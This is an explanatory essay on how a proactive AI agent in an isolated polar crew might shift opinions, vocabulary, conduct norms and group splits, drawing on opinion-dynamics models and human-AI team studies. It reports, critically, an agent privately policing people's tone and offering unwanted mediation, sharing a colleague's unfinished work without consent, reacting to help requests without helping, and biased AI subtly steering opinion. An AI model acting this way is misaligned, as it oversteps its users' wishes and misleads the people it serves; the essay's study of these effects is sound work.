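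The weight people give each other's opinions probably changes over a few months. In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016), 30 small groups discussed 15 issues in a row. For each issue, they considered how confident someone should be of success before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one. People who had influenced earlier decisions became less open to influence on later ones, while those who had not became more open. The effect grew as the groups worked through the issues.

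In the researchers' simulations of a six-member group, one member ended up with nearly all the influence and the other five became almost completely open to it. This did not happen when all members gave each other equal weight on every issue. Friedkin and his colleagues also link how attached people are to their starting view with how confident they are in themselves. If the crew's decisions kept ending near the agent's figure, members might therefore lose some of the attachment that held them at 131 drums. No AI took part in these groups, so that last step is a guess.

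Neither model allows an opinion outside the group's starting range, a limit that *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) sets out formally. Real people can talk each other into something more extreme than any of them first wanted. For example, a crew frightened by a long storm might settle on 250 drums, which neither equation can produce.

The equations also leave out evidence. Oskar could measure how much fuel the generators burn in a week, and everyone might then agree on 160 drums by Monday. The equations don't distinguish good influence from bad either. If the station really needs 200 drums, the crew whose estimate moved furthest is the safest.

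An agent may not even need to state an opinion to influence the group. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a model related to Friedkin and Johnsen's to simulate a social network in which people express their opinions with the help of a biased AI. The average opinion shifted towards the AI's bias in the long run. The size of the shift depended on how people's stubbornness and use of AI changed with their opinions. At the station, this could happen if Malik had the agent polish his objections and it made each one slightly milder than he meant.

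### Borrowed words and borrowed attention

The weights in the fuel example are invented, and nobody has measured an agent's influence weight in a crew over months. But researchers have measured whether people pick up an AI's words and what people talk about after it speaks.

Both measures appear in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, the experiment in which some teams seemed to bond against a robotic voice. In the newest version, published in April 2026, Christoph Riedl, Saiph Savage and Josie Zvelebilova describe AI as a "social forcefield". They put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four and gave each team 40 minutes on a video call to work out the hidden rules behind a set of cursed treasure chests. Every five to seven minutes, a voice assistant called the Puzzle Master gave a clue. The clues were recorded, so the assistant could not react to the team. Half the teams got useful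 clues and half got misleading or empty ones. Some teams heard an actor's voice, and others heard one generated by a speech program.

The chests carried unfamiliar symbols, so the teams had to find their own words for them. One team mentioned the gems seven times in the first 15 minutes and always called them "diamonds". Then the Puzzle Master used the word "gem" in a clue. The team mentioned them eight more times before the next clue and said "gem" every time, although the clue hadn't helped. Another team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for the symbol the assistant called "quadruple bypass".

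People who work together settle on shared words even without an assistant. To allow for this, Riedl and colleagues compared things the assistant had just mentioned with things it had not, over the same few minutes. They scored how often people used its terms, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). For the main elements of the puzzle, the score rose by 0.06 on average after a clue. The rise was 0.15 when the clues were useful and the voice was human, and about zero when the clues were useless and the voice was robotic.

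The score for minor words such as "gem" followed a different pattern, rising by about 0.11 in teams with useless clues and falling by 0.16 in teams with useful ones. Riedl and colleagues conclude that people can resist a bad adviser on the main question and still pick up its vocabulary elsewhere. That may be right, but it does not explain why teams with a good adviser moved away from its minor words.

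The effect on attention was clearer. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, even when its clues were useless and they trusted it less. About 77% of the participants disagreed that it was part of their team. A proactive agent at the station might influence the crew mostly by choosing what they talk about. If it posts about fuel every Sunday, the six may spend Sunday dinner on fuel and never discuss Wen's instruments, even if they all reject its fuel figure.

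The experiment had only five teams for each combination of voice and clues. The paper also reports an effect on how similarly teammates understood their strategy, but the published significance level does not match the test statistic, so this finding is hard to rely on. No team received the same clues from a person or on paper. Riedl and colleagues think written instructions would probably have had a similar effect, so the result may not be specific to AI. Unlike written instructions, however, an AI agent can keep posting new messages for months.

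Their other experiment tested carry-over, an effect that continues after the agent is silenced or removed. Ninety-seven people used ChatGPT to draft replies to five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm or formal. An experimenter who did not know which version each person had used then interviewed them for about five minutes.

Participants carried some of their chatbot's wording into the interviews, but there is little evidence that they adopted its approach to complaints. On average, each utterance in the interviews contained 3.00 words that the person's own chatbot had used, compared with 2.79 words used by the chatbot of somebody in the other condition, or about one extra word in every five utterances. Participants had also written down, before and after using the chatbot, how a service team should handle complaints. The planned comparison of those answers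 found no reliable difference between the warm and formal versions, although the answers were short and the test could have missed a small one.

### Forty rounds of describing one shape

Repeated contact is closer to what a crew would experience. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play 40 rounds of a description game. Each round, the players formed random pairs and looked at the same abstract shape. Each player wrote one sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. Closer matches earned more money. Players knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones.

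The researchers varied how many of the 24 players were agents, and measured how similar all the descriptions were in the last round:

| Agents | People | Similarity in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seem to have helped the group agree, a moderate number made agreement harder, and a large majority of agents produced strong agreement again. The station, with one agent among seven members (14%), would be closest to the group with three agents among 24 (12.5%).

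In that group, agreement was 8.0% stronger than among people alone, and the agents apparently adapted more than the people did. Chen and colleagues measured how much closer each player came to the other side's original descriptions. The agents moved 0.822 on average and the people 0.575, but with only three agents this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.135). In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved reliably further than agents.

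The group with the lowest proportion of agents therefore looks most like the version of the winter in which the agent gives way, although its agents moved about 1.4 times as far as the people rather than four times. But even this group had three agents, and no group had just one. Agents built on the same model described the shape in similar ways from the start, so a player who met two of them could hear much the same phrase from both. A single agent has no second agent to repeat its wording, though it can talk to all six members of the crew on the same evening.

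The agreed descriptions also changed, from words such as "rabbit" and "sit" where people led to words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical" where agents were the majority. People in the agent-majority group were less happy with the final description than people in the group with three agents, although the two groups agreed about equally strongly. A crew's agreement on a plan is therefore weak evidence that its members like it.

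Chen and colleagues also traced which side had spread the words and ideas that lasted. A score of 0.5 means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. When agents made up a third of the players, they scored 0.607 for words. This score already corrects for group size, so the agents' lead was smaller than it sounds when the paper describes it as 60.7% of the final words. Agents influenced words more than ideas in the groups with three and eight agents, but ideas more than words in groups with 12 or more.

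In a further test, the researchers formed new groups with eight agents and instructed the agents either to keep to their own wording or to imitate their partners. Agreement was 9.6% lower with persistent agents than with ordinary ones, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, more than doubled, from 0.60 to 1.30. With imitating agents, this relative influence fell to 0.34, and agreement did not change reliably.

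The agents had more influence over the ideas because they refused to change their views, as the DeGroot model would suggest. In that model, if the stubborn members all hold one view, everyone else eventually adopts it, but these people had not done so after 40 rounds. With a smaller AI model that could not keep its descriptions consistent, agreement rose to 0.725, close to the level among people alone.

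People also resisted partners they believed to be AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's sentence. After adjusting for how similar the sentence was to their own and to the group's, their willingness was about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they suspected an AI. At the station, everyone knows which messages come from the agent, so it might have less influence than agents that could pass as people.

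Judging by the number of participants, Chen and colleagues ran only one group at each proportion. Players in a group influenced one another, so one catchy phrase in an early round could have raised or lowered agreement across the whole group. The statistical tests do not rule this out. Every group also described the same shape, and the players earned money by agreeing. Ruth's crew has reasons to agree about fuel too, but it also bears the consequences of what it decides.

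### Two weeks after the conversation

People usually hold moral judgements more firmly than descriptions of an odd shape. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied whether changes in moral judgements lasted after contact with an AI had ended. They asked 124 people to judge 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, the same people discussed each dilemma with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and then judged the dilemma again. For about half of them, the chatbot argued from moral rules, and for the rest, it argued for the best overall outcome. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas again without AI.

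Right after the conversations, people who had used the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rules than the others did, by 0.90 standard deviations. People who had used the outcome-based chatbot leaned more towards outcomes, by 0.98. Two weeks later, these large differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Only the lean towards rules had weakened reliably, and it was still above its original level.

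Every participant in this experiment used a chatbot, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the same dilemmas repeatedly. But each chatbot strengthened only the way of thinking it argued for, which practice alone would be unlikely to produce. In a second experiment, the influence extended to people's views on social and political policies.

This is the best evidence here that an AI's influence can outlast contact with it, but each person talked to the chatbot and judged the dilemmas alone. In a crew, Hana and Pieter would discuss the same question over dinner. They might keep reminding each other of the agent's arguments if both had been talking to it, but if only Hana had, Pieter might talk her out of them.

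The results also do not show how much of the differences would remain three months after the conversations. If the differences kept shrinking by the same fraction every two weeks, about 3% of the lean towards rules and 15% of the lean towards outcomes would remain. If the fading stopped after the first two weeks, 59% and 74% would remain, respectively. The two measurements taken after the conversations fit both possibilities.

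### What only months could show

The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models differ most after an agent has gone. Suppose Ruth turns the agent off in week 26. In the DeGroot model, the crew has no attachment to its starting view and stays at the 174 drums it has reached. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a crew with an attachment of 0.1 has reached 131 drums and moves back toward its starting view by a tenth of the remaining distance each week. It is at about 125 drums after two weeks and 108 after three months. To tell lasting influence from slow recovery, researchers would have to keep asking the crew about fuel long after the agent was turned off. None of the experiments here did anything like this with a group.

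Changes in wording and opinion may also build up at different speeds. The team that dropped "diamonds" switched completely to "gem" within five minutes. An effect like that could look dramatic in one session and grow no further, because everyone has already adopted the new word. An opinion that moves by one drum a week would change too little to notice in one session, but the shift would be important by spring. The result of a forty-minute puzzle session therefore can't be scaled up to predict the effect over nine months, and a weak effect in one session doesn't rule out a strong one later.

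The agent's novelty may also wear off. If its weight started at 0.05 and halved every month, the agent would close only about a third of the gap, even if it never moved and no matter how long the winter lasted.

The crew and the agent could also influence each other, whereas a recorded voice can't be influenced by its listeners. The agent reads the chat, where people have begun to use its phrases, and its notes may record those phrases as the crew's own, much as they preserved Oskar's sentence about the heating. By August, Malik could be repeating the agent's phrases back to it, and neither would have a record of who used them first.

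## Rules of conduct and speaking freely

An agent can also change how people treat each other. Suppose that in March Malik writes in the station chat that Pieter's stew could seal a fuel line. Pieter offers him a second helping for the generator, and everyone laughs. That evening the agent sends Malik a private message suggesting that the joke may have hurt Pieter. Malik stops joking about the food. Nobody else knows why, and Pieter starts to wonder whether he has offended Malik.

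### How a rule forms

Many norms start by accident. Someone does something, the others react, and after a while people expect that reaction. If Oskar admits in the chat that he misread a gauge and Ruth thanks him for saying so, Wen is a little more likely to own up to her next mistake. By April the crew may expect people to report mistakes and may be cold toward anyone who hides one.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) uses a definition in which a norm rests on empirical expectations, about what other people do, and injunctive expectations, about what other people think one ought to do. Cooperation lasts while the two agree and erodes when they diverge. If all six believe people should wash their mugs but find dirty ones in the sink every morning, the rule won't last long.

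An agent can influence both kinds. Praising Oskar's admission in front of everyone signals approval, and correcting Malik signals disapproval. If the agent interrupts an argument, people may conclude that they shouldn't have been arguing. Even if it stays silent, people may write differently when they know it is reading.

The rest of the group can't react to a private correction. If Ruth had told Malik off in the chat, Pieter could have said that he liked the joke. After a private message, Malik has to guess whether the crew shares the agent's view. Nobody has compared private and public corrections by an agent over months, so we don't know how much this matters.

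### Manners around a snack robot

*Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) is an early account of norms forming around a machine at work. The robot, Snackbot, delivered snacks on one floor of a university computer science building for four months in 2011. It was about 1.4 metres tall, had a mouth made of lights, and made small talk that a hidden operator chose from a script. Twenty-one people used the service for two months each.

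People learned how to treat Snackbot by watching each other. One participant used to tell it to go away, until she overheard a colleague wishing it a good day and decided to be nicer. Another told the robot that somebody would probably program it to choose stops for a building tour. An officemate said this had hurt Snackbot's feelings, and the participant apologised to it at the next visit. The participant knew the robot had no feelings but did not want to look rude in front of colleagues.

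People sometimes followed the new manners even when doing so served no purpose. When Snackbot froze in the middle of a conversation, people hesitated to take the snacks they had ordered, because onlookers would ask why they were stealing from the robot.

People in one corridor had mostly kept to themselves, but they began coming out to chat on what they called "Snackbot days". Some also decided that the robot had a crush on one woman, because it visited her first and seemed to talk to her longer. The recordings showed that it spoke as many words to her as to anyone else. An agent that served all six people at the station equally could therefore still get a reputation for having favourites. In a shared laboratory, people began impersonating whoever was out when the robot came by. When Lee and colleagues asked, nobody could explain how this had started.

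Each participant met the robot about nine times for just over a minute each, so these habits developed over roughly ten minutes of direct contact per person. References to the robot as a friend or as part of "us" rose from 13% in the first four visits to 25% later. Lee and colleagues also report that people became more patient and smiled more, but the averages they print show the opposite, so those two results are hard to use.

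Five of the 21 people saw no point in socialising with a machine. The study did not include a floor without a robot for comparison, and the free snacks probably improved everyone's mood.

The concern about how one looks to colleagues has since appeared in research on conversational AI. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a voice agent called Lisa to video calls held by 18 pairs of people. Participants readily disagreed with Lisa but held back more than they would have alone, and some said this was because their partner was watching. At the station, Wen might put up with an irritating agent mainly because she doesn't want the others to see her being rude to it.

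### Five months with Team Agent

Google has tested something much closer to the station's agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, which the company placed in the chats and documents of more than 20 of its own teams. Each team's copy had its own memory. Without being asked, the agent could file bug reports, schedule meetings, summarise discussions, react with emojis and message people privately. Its developers also gave it a coaching role, so it could comment on how people communicated and suggest moving a difficult conversation elsewhere.

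Over five months, the teams and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, over 11,000 of them responses from the agent. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

The private messages about tone caused some of the strongest reactions. In one team, the agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and wrote privately to object to its language and mood, which alarmed the interviewee who described it. Another interviewee now felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid a complaint from the agent.

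But some people admired the agent for the same habit. An engineering lead once told it in a team channel to stop talking. The agent replied privately that it would have preferred to hear this in private. The lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot, and a colleague thought the agent was encouraging good behaviour. One manager could imagine it pointing out the manager's own bad conduct when nobody else was willing to. Ruth might need that more than anyone else at the station, since the other five depend on her until November.

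Team Agent also tried to settle disputes that did not exist. When people on one team expressed different views in a lively discussion, it offered to arrange a meeting between them, though they were happy to carry on in the chat. Another interviewee pointed out that such an offer obliges someone to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted. If the agent did this whenever Wen and Oskar argued about the heating, they might start treating an ordinary disagreement as a quarrel, or stop having it where the agent could see.

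When someone on a team asked for help in the chat and the agent reacted, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with the request. The person who described this called it a "bystander effect" and said the agent was not in fact helping. This would be dangerous in winter. Suppose Wen, alone on the night shift, writes that she can smell diesel near the generator room, and the agent answers with a thumbs-up. Oskar wakes, sees the reaction and goes back to sleep. The agent would do less harm if it stayed silent until it had something useful to say, or if it said plainly that no person had answered yet.

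The agent also shared work before people were ready. One interviewee had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues that they would see it soon. The agent promptly posted the link. It had permission to open the file, but the interviewee had not wanted anyone to see the poster yet.

Several people felt watched. One compared the agent to Big Brother and suspected that their team was using its chat less. Another had worked to make the team's chat a place for candid conversation and felt that the agent undermined this. Some moved to private chats without the agent, either to discuss sensitive subjects such as hiring or to keep a space of their own. Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. They attribute the discomfort to the agent taking part in the conversation and behaving like a colleague.

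Feeling watched doesn't always make people behave more strictly. In *Let's Be Honest*, a field study of honesty around food by Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues, people suspected that a robot was monitoring them and took more snacks anyway.

Users also reported benefits, and one called Team Agent a "lifesaver". It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a senior colleague then approved the document. When two people were filling a 1,500-person channel with messages, it asked them to continue in a side thread, which a human colleague might have found awkward to do. One interviewee was glad when it privately warned them that their work had drifted from the team's plan. Another said it had found a bug in a way that no person would have tried.

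The study includes 41,000 turns, but its evidence about norms comes only from the 17 interviews. Qadri and colleagues did not use the chat records to check whether people wrote less or became less frank. Eight of the 17 interviewees had used the agent for a month or less, including four for about a week, and only four had used it for all five months. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common a problem was.

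The participants, the researchers and the agent's developers all worked for one technology company, and 11 of the participants were software engineers. The developers co-wrote the paper, but researchers who had not built the agent ran the interviews and the analysis, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymous quotations. The developers had made Team Agent highly proactive, partly to see how people would react. A less proactive agent might cause less trouble but also find fewer lost documents.

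### A supportive AI and a contrarian one

Team Agent was friendly by design, and some people disliked it for that. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an AI's manner more directly in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*. They studied 905 people in 572 groups of three, each with up to two AI members. Each group chatted for ten minutes about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a film plot. The AI was either supportive, encouraging people and building agreement, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and disagreeing. Participants did not know that an AI might be present, and they identified AI teammates correctly only 31% of the time.

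Afterwards, people rated their psychological safety, or how safe they felt taking risks with the group, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. Those in groups of two people and one contrarian AI scored 0.67 standard deviations lower than those in all-human groups. A supportive AI made no reliable difference to these ratings. Independent raters, who didn't know which groups had an AI, scored the quality of discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower with a contrarian AI and 0.59 higher with a supportive one.

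When people repeated the survival task alone, those who had argued with the contrarian AI did improve more than those from all-human groups, by about 0.85 standard deviations. If the same happened at the station, an agent that kept challenging Ruth's fuel estimate might give everyone a better estimate but make them less willing to admit mistakes.

The AI's language differed greatly between the two manners, but this explained little of the drop in psychological safety. Yan and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as the AI disrupting turn-taking or breaking people's expectations. Telling an agent to phrase its objections more warmly might therefore not be enough.

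These results may be less general than they look. The main figures appear to come from too few groups to cover all three tasks, so they may describe only one of them. The AI also took a person's place, as in the 20-minute experiments on who speaks, and participants who felt attacked usually thought the attacker was a person. Malik would know that his critic was the agent and might shrug off the criticism. In the five-week student study, where everyone knew about the AI, students found the challenging agent more helpful.

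### When nobody can see who did what

Mutzner and colleagues found that an artificial group member had almost no effect. Their 236 participants played a game about contributing to a common fund, in groups of three people and one computer-controlled player. The researchers told some groups that this player was a human and others that it was an AI.

In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into the fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players. If everyone gave everything, each ended the round with 400 × 1.5 ÷ 4 = 150 tokens. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the three ended with 112.5 each and the fourth with 212.5, including the 100 tokens kept. Each player could therefore earn more by holding back, even though the group earned the most when everyone gave everything.

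Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 by the end, as they usually do in such games. They differed by 0.4 tokens between groups with a "human" and groups with an "AI", and an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, whatever the fourth player's label. When they later made a one-off choice whether to cooperate with a member of their old group, the label again made no reliable difference.

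The researchers also used the game to measure the two kinds of expectation. The median participant thought that the others gave 40.8 tokens, almost exactly what they did give (41.0), and that the others approved of giving slightly more (45.6).

The conduct of the fourth player, a machine, also had surprisingly little effect on how people played. In some groups it gave everything in every round, and in others it gave nothing. This changed each person's payoff by 37.5 tokens a round, but people's own contributions did not differ reliably between the two kinds of group.

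These results seem to contradict those of the ten-minute chats, perhaps because the two experiments gave people very different information. Players in the game saw only the group's total and could not talk, so they couldn't tell who had been selfish, whereas every remark in the chats came with a name. The station is much more like the chats in this respect. Both experiments suggest that an agent can affect a group, or fail to, without people thinking much about whether it is an AI. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings where nobody can identify individual contributions.

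The game is probably most relevant to the station's shared supplies, such as hot water. The crew will respond to the tank level if that is all they see, but the agent would change the game by announcing that Pieter's shower lasted eleven minutes.

### Whether one agent can overturn a norm

A single agent might change a crew's norms, even though the six people in the crew can carry on as before. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority has to be to change what everyone does. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

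The researchers then added people instructed to use the same new name every time. In five groups, this minority made up 21% or less of the group, and by the end only 6% of the ordinary players, on average, were using the new name. In the other five, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and most of the group switched in all five. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the minority that failed.

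A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the change is sudden. Suppose each player remembers their last 12 partners and uses whichever name more than half of them used. At first, only the minority uses the new name. If the minority is one in seven players, the chance that at least seven of a player's last 12 partners used the new name is about 1 in 2,000. If it is a quarter, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the next switch more likely, so a group with the larger minority can adopt the new name, while a group with the smaller one rarely starts to.

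By headcount, the station's agent is one in seven, or 14%, which would be too small a minority. One human ally would make it two in seven, or 29%. If the agent keeps asking people to log every litre of fuel and Wen does so too, the others might follow.

But the model depends on encounters, and a headcount doesn't measure those well when one member can talk to everyone at once. Suppose 20 of Oskar's 40 daily exchanges about station business are with the agent. Its way of doing things then makes up half of what he encounters, but almost none of what Pieter encounters, because Pieter writes to it only twice a week. The agent could be far above the threshold for Oskar and far below it for Pieter. Centola and colleagues did not test this extension of the model.

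There are good reasons not to count each of the agent's messages as a vote. Players in the naming game lost money whenever they failed to match their partner, but people chatting with an agent have less reason to match it, because it usually understands them whatever words they use. The agent would have more power over a rule it could enforce, for example by refusing supply requests that lacked a date. It has less power over jokes about stew, because Malik wants to make Pieter laugh, not the agent. People may also treat twenty reminders from one source as a single opinion, or discount them because the source is a machine. In the description game, people were less willing to copy partners they suspected of being AI, and Chen and colleagues found that this reluctance disappeared only when agents made up three quarters of the players.

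Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Their players were anonymous, had equal power and had only money as a reason to keep the old name. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites later work showing that the size of the minority needed depends on how encounters are structured, and a message that six people read together is a different kind of encounter from a conversation between two. At a station with seven members, one member is 14% of the group and two are 29%, so a 25% threshold is of little use in predicting what will happen there.

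The Team Agent interviews suggest that a norm can also change without a tipping point. The person who felt obliged to be positive had not accepted the agent's standards, and others took their frank conversations elsewhere. A chat can become more guarded even though every member still thinks that people should speak freely, because each sees the others being careful. In the terms of the fund game, members' empirical expectation that others will speak freely has collapsed, while their injunctive expectation is unchanged.

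### Asking the crew first

Many of the people who disliked Team Agent objected to how it was introduced. One said it had been "thrust upon us". Members of teams that had chosen to experiment with AI were more forgiving of its mistakes, and one compared it to a puppy.

Google had every team member sign a consent agreement before the agent joined, and the agent could start private conversations only with people on an approved list. Yet one interviewee could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive private messages from it. A team administrator managed these settings, so a person could be on the list without feeling that they had chosen to be. People who sign an agreement at the start also may not know what they will mind months later.

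Groups can work out their own rules for an agent. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how the first author added a personal AI agent called Liv to nine group chats with friends, about 15 to 20 people in all. The six main groups each developed different rules for Liv, ranging from a formal consent process to treating the chat as a place to try to trip it up. The station's crew could also decide what it wants, but Malik can't leave the station the way a friend can leave a chat. He may also find it hard to refuse something that Ruth supports. A secret vote every month or two would make it easier for him to object, though the crew would still have to decide what to do if one person said no and five said yes.

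### Letting the agent earn its permissions

Several interviewees thought that an agent should start with little freedom and gain more as people came to trust it, as a new employee does. One complained that Team Agent had "asserted its space" without earning it. Another team had treated it as a new hire and kept it to low-risk tasks in their own chat, where they could correct its mistakes. Qadri and colleagues recommend that developers build this gradual increase in freedom into agents.

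For the station, that could mean an agent that only answers questions in February, posts reminders from March, and comments on people's behaviour only if the crew later asks it to. But success at one task may predict little about another. An interviewee said that Team Agent was excellent at some things and terrible at others in a way that people rarely are, for example debugging well but getting the social norms wrong. An agent with a perfect record on fuel logs might still fail to recognise a joke, so it would have to earn each kind of permission separately.

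A trial period also has to be longer than most people would guess. Suppose one in twenty of the agent's unprompted comments does some harm. If the crew judges it on 30 comments, there is about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) that all of them will be harmless and the agent will pass. If the company then changed the underlying model, the crew's trust would be based on the old model's comments.

### Writing the rules down

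One interviewee suggested giving agents a code of conduct like the one employees have, with some rules for the whole organisation and others for each team. A code could settle the questions that caused the most trouble at Google: whether the agent may message people privately, comment on their tone, propose meetings or react to a call for help. The crew could add rules for its own members, such as not asking the agent to write complaints about each other.

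Simple prohibitions would probably work better than general advice, because the crew can easily check whether the agent has obeyed "never message anyone privately about tone", while six people could disagree all winter about whether it has been tactful. But many of the most important rules are hard to write. One of the Google interviewees said even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information should stay within the team.

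A code of conduct is useful only if the agent follows it, and users could not always tell whether Team Agent had registered a request. When one user asked it to respond less, it agreed, but they did not know what had changed in its memory. The crew would need to be able to inspect the agent's standing instructions as well as correct its notes.

### Keeping some places free of the agent

Some Google teams had already made themselves chats without the agent, and Qadri and colleagues suggest that organisations explicitly set aside such spaces. Team Agent also had a tag that people could add to a message or document to stop the agent reading it. But the tag shows everyone else in the group that the writer has something to keep from the agent.

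The experiment with Lisa suggests that how a group arranges the separation matters. In one version of the calls, Lisa waited outside the discussion until someone invited her in. Most pairs did so early, often out of curiosity, and then kept her there to the end even when she annoyed them. Sending her away meant negotiating with the other person, and one participant who didn't want her there gave in to avoid friction. So a crew that has to agree each time to exclude its agent may seldom do it. With a fixed arrangement, such as no agent on Sundays, nobody would have to ask.

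In another version, pairs talked on a shared call without Lisa, but each person could consult her in a private room. Pairs used this to divide up the work. Some people also asked her for help in winning arguments with their partner, and in one pair both did so separately. They brought back the parts of her answers that suited them, sometimes claimed more support from her than she had given, and were less likely to notice when she had steered them. When she was present for both, people tended to look after each other. One participant noticed that Lisa kept taking their side, worried that their partner felt crowded out, and began to support the partner's ideas.

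Johnson and colleagues studied pairs in short discussions, gave one person in each pair stronger preferences than the other, and designed Lisa to be subtly persuasive. A crew might therefore behave better than these pairs did. But a conversation held without the agent is still partly shaped by it if everyone has rehearsed with the agent beforehand.

The agent already hears nothing at the station's dinner table. Ruth could protect that privacy with two rules: nobody consults the agent during dinner, and nobody reports the conversation to it afterwards without asking the others. The drawback of the second rule is that decisions made at dinner would reach the agent's notes only if the crew agreed on what to write. After the argument about the heating, Wen might think the rule is still worth having.

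## Alliances and conflict in isolated crews

Suppose Pieter, Wen and Malik all went to school in French and tend to speak it together, while Ruth, Oskar and Hana speak English. The shared agent can use both languages, but the office at home set it up in English, and it gives fuller answers to English questions. By June, the French speakers usually sit at one end of the dinner table. An argument about the laboratory heating that began between Oskar and Wen now looks more like one between the French and English speakers.

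Nobody has studied an agent in a crew that is splitting like this, but researchers have watched several crews split without one. Their work shows the kind of group an agent would join.

### Why people who can't leave are worth studying

At the station, the same six people eat every meal together from February to November. If Oskar hums while he eats, Malik will hear it at about 800 meals. Office workers who fall out can go home, change teams or complain to a friend, but at the station, outside help may be months away.

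*Living on the edge* describes how isolation and confinement together can make people overreact to minor disputes. Separated from their families and unable to get away from the crew, they may start taking professional disagreements personally. The paper links this kind of built-up tension to a physical fight and sexual harassment during SFINCSS-99, a 105-day simulation of life on a space station.

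According to Landon, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Performance and Behavioral Health Decrements*, no reliable data from real spaceflight show how much team-level factors affect a crew's results, and life on the International Space Station differs too much from a trip to Mars to stand in for one. NASA therefore relies on studies of crews at Antarctic stations and in simulated missions. The report also notes that a team can be a source of stress but often protects its members from it.

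Isolated crews are also useful for research because few people join or leave, so when the pattern of friendships changes, newcomers are rarely the reason. But a winter of work yields data on only one group, whose members passed medical and psychological screening and chose to go.

### Ten months at Concordia

The most detailed recent study, *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026), followed 12 people through a ten-month mission at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau. From mid-February to mid-November, nobody outside can help the station's crew. The nearest other station is 560 kilometres away, and the average winter temperature is −51 °C. Most of the 12 were French or Italian. Two of the original crew left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements, and two others replaced them.

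Crew members wore small sensors on their chests during the day for two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The sensors recorded a contact when two people faced each other within about 1 to 1.5 metres. At the end of each two-week period, everyone answered questionnaires about loneliness, suspicious thoughts, cohesion, conflict and their own performance.

Loneliness and conflict rose over the mission, while cohesion and self-rated performance fell. These trends were statistically reliable, although only nine or ten people answered every round.

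Suspicion also grew. One scale, scored from 16 to 80, measured the belief that other people are watching or discussing you, with statements such as "I spent time thinking about crew members gossiping about me." The average rose from 18.5 in month 3 to 22.4 in month 6. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose it after seeing the rise in their data, and the published significance level of 0.03 fits only a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06. But both this belief and the belief that others mean harm also increased in a model that used all four rounds of measurements.

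People also spent more of their contact time with others of their own nationality, most strongly in month 9. Ruth's crew, for example, has two language groups of three, so 9 of the 15 possible pairs include one person from each group. If the crew mixed at random, members would spend 60% of their contact time with someone from the other group, and a lower share would indicate clustering. Cantisani and colleagues corrected for the number of possible pairs in a similar way. However, they could not fully separate the effect of nationality from that of work, because researchers and technicians have different jobs and schedules, and the sensors recorded both working hours and free time.

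Most surprisingly, in rounds when people had more contact than usual for them, they tended to report more conflict and suspicion, lower cohesion and worse performance. Perhaps close quarters cause friction. Lonely or mistrustful people may also seek company and find it disappointing, or people in the middle of the network may get caught between factions. The sensor data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the sensors record an argument and a friendly chat the same way.

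The paper's results show less daily contact in month 9 than in month 1, but its discussion describes an increase. Contact and conflict might be linked only because both grew over the winter, but that explanation works only if contact increased. The sensors recorded no contact on about 40% of the days people should have worn them, partly because people took them off. The station's doctor noticed that some did so deliberately when they were also withdrawing from the others.

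No AI agent took part in the study, but it describes the kind of crew an agent might be talking to by midwinter, in which some people have begun to wonder who is gossiping about them. The agent's private conversations could feed that worry. This last point is an inference, and Cantisani and colleagues warn against treating even their own findings as typical, since they studied a single crew.

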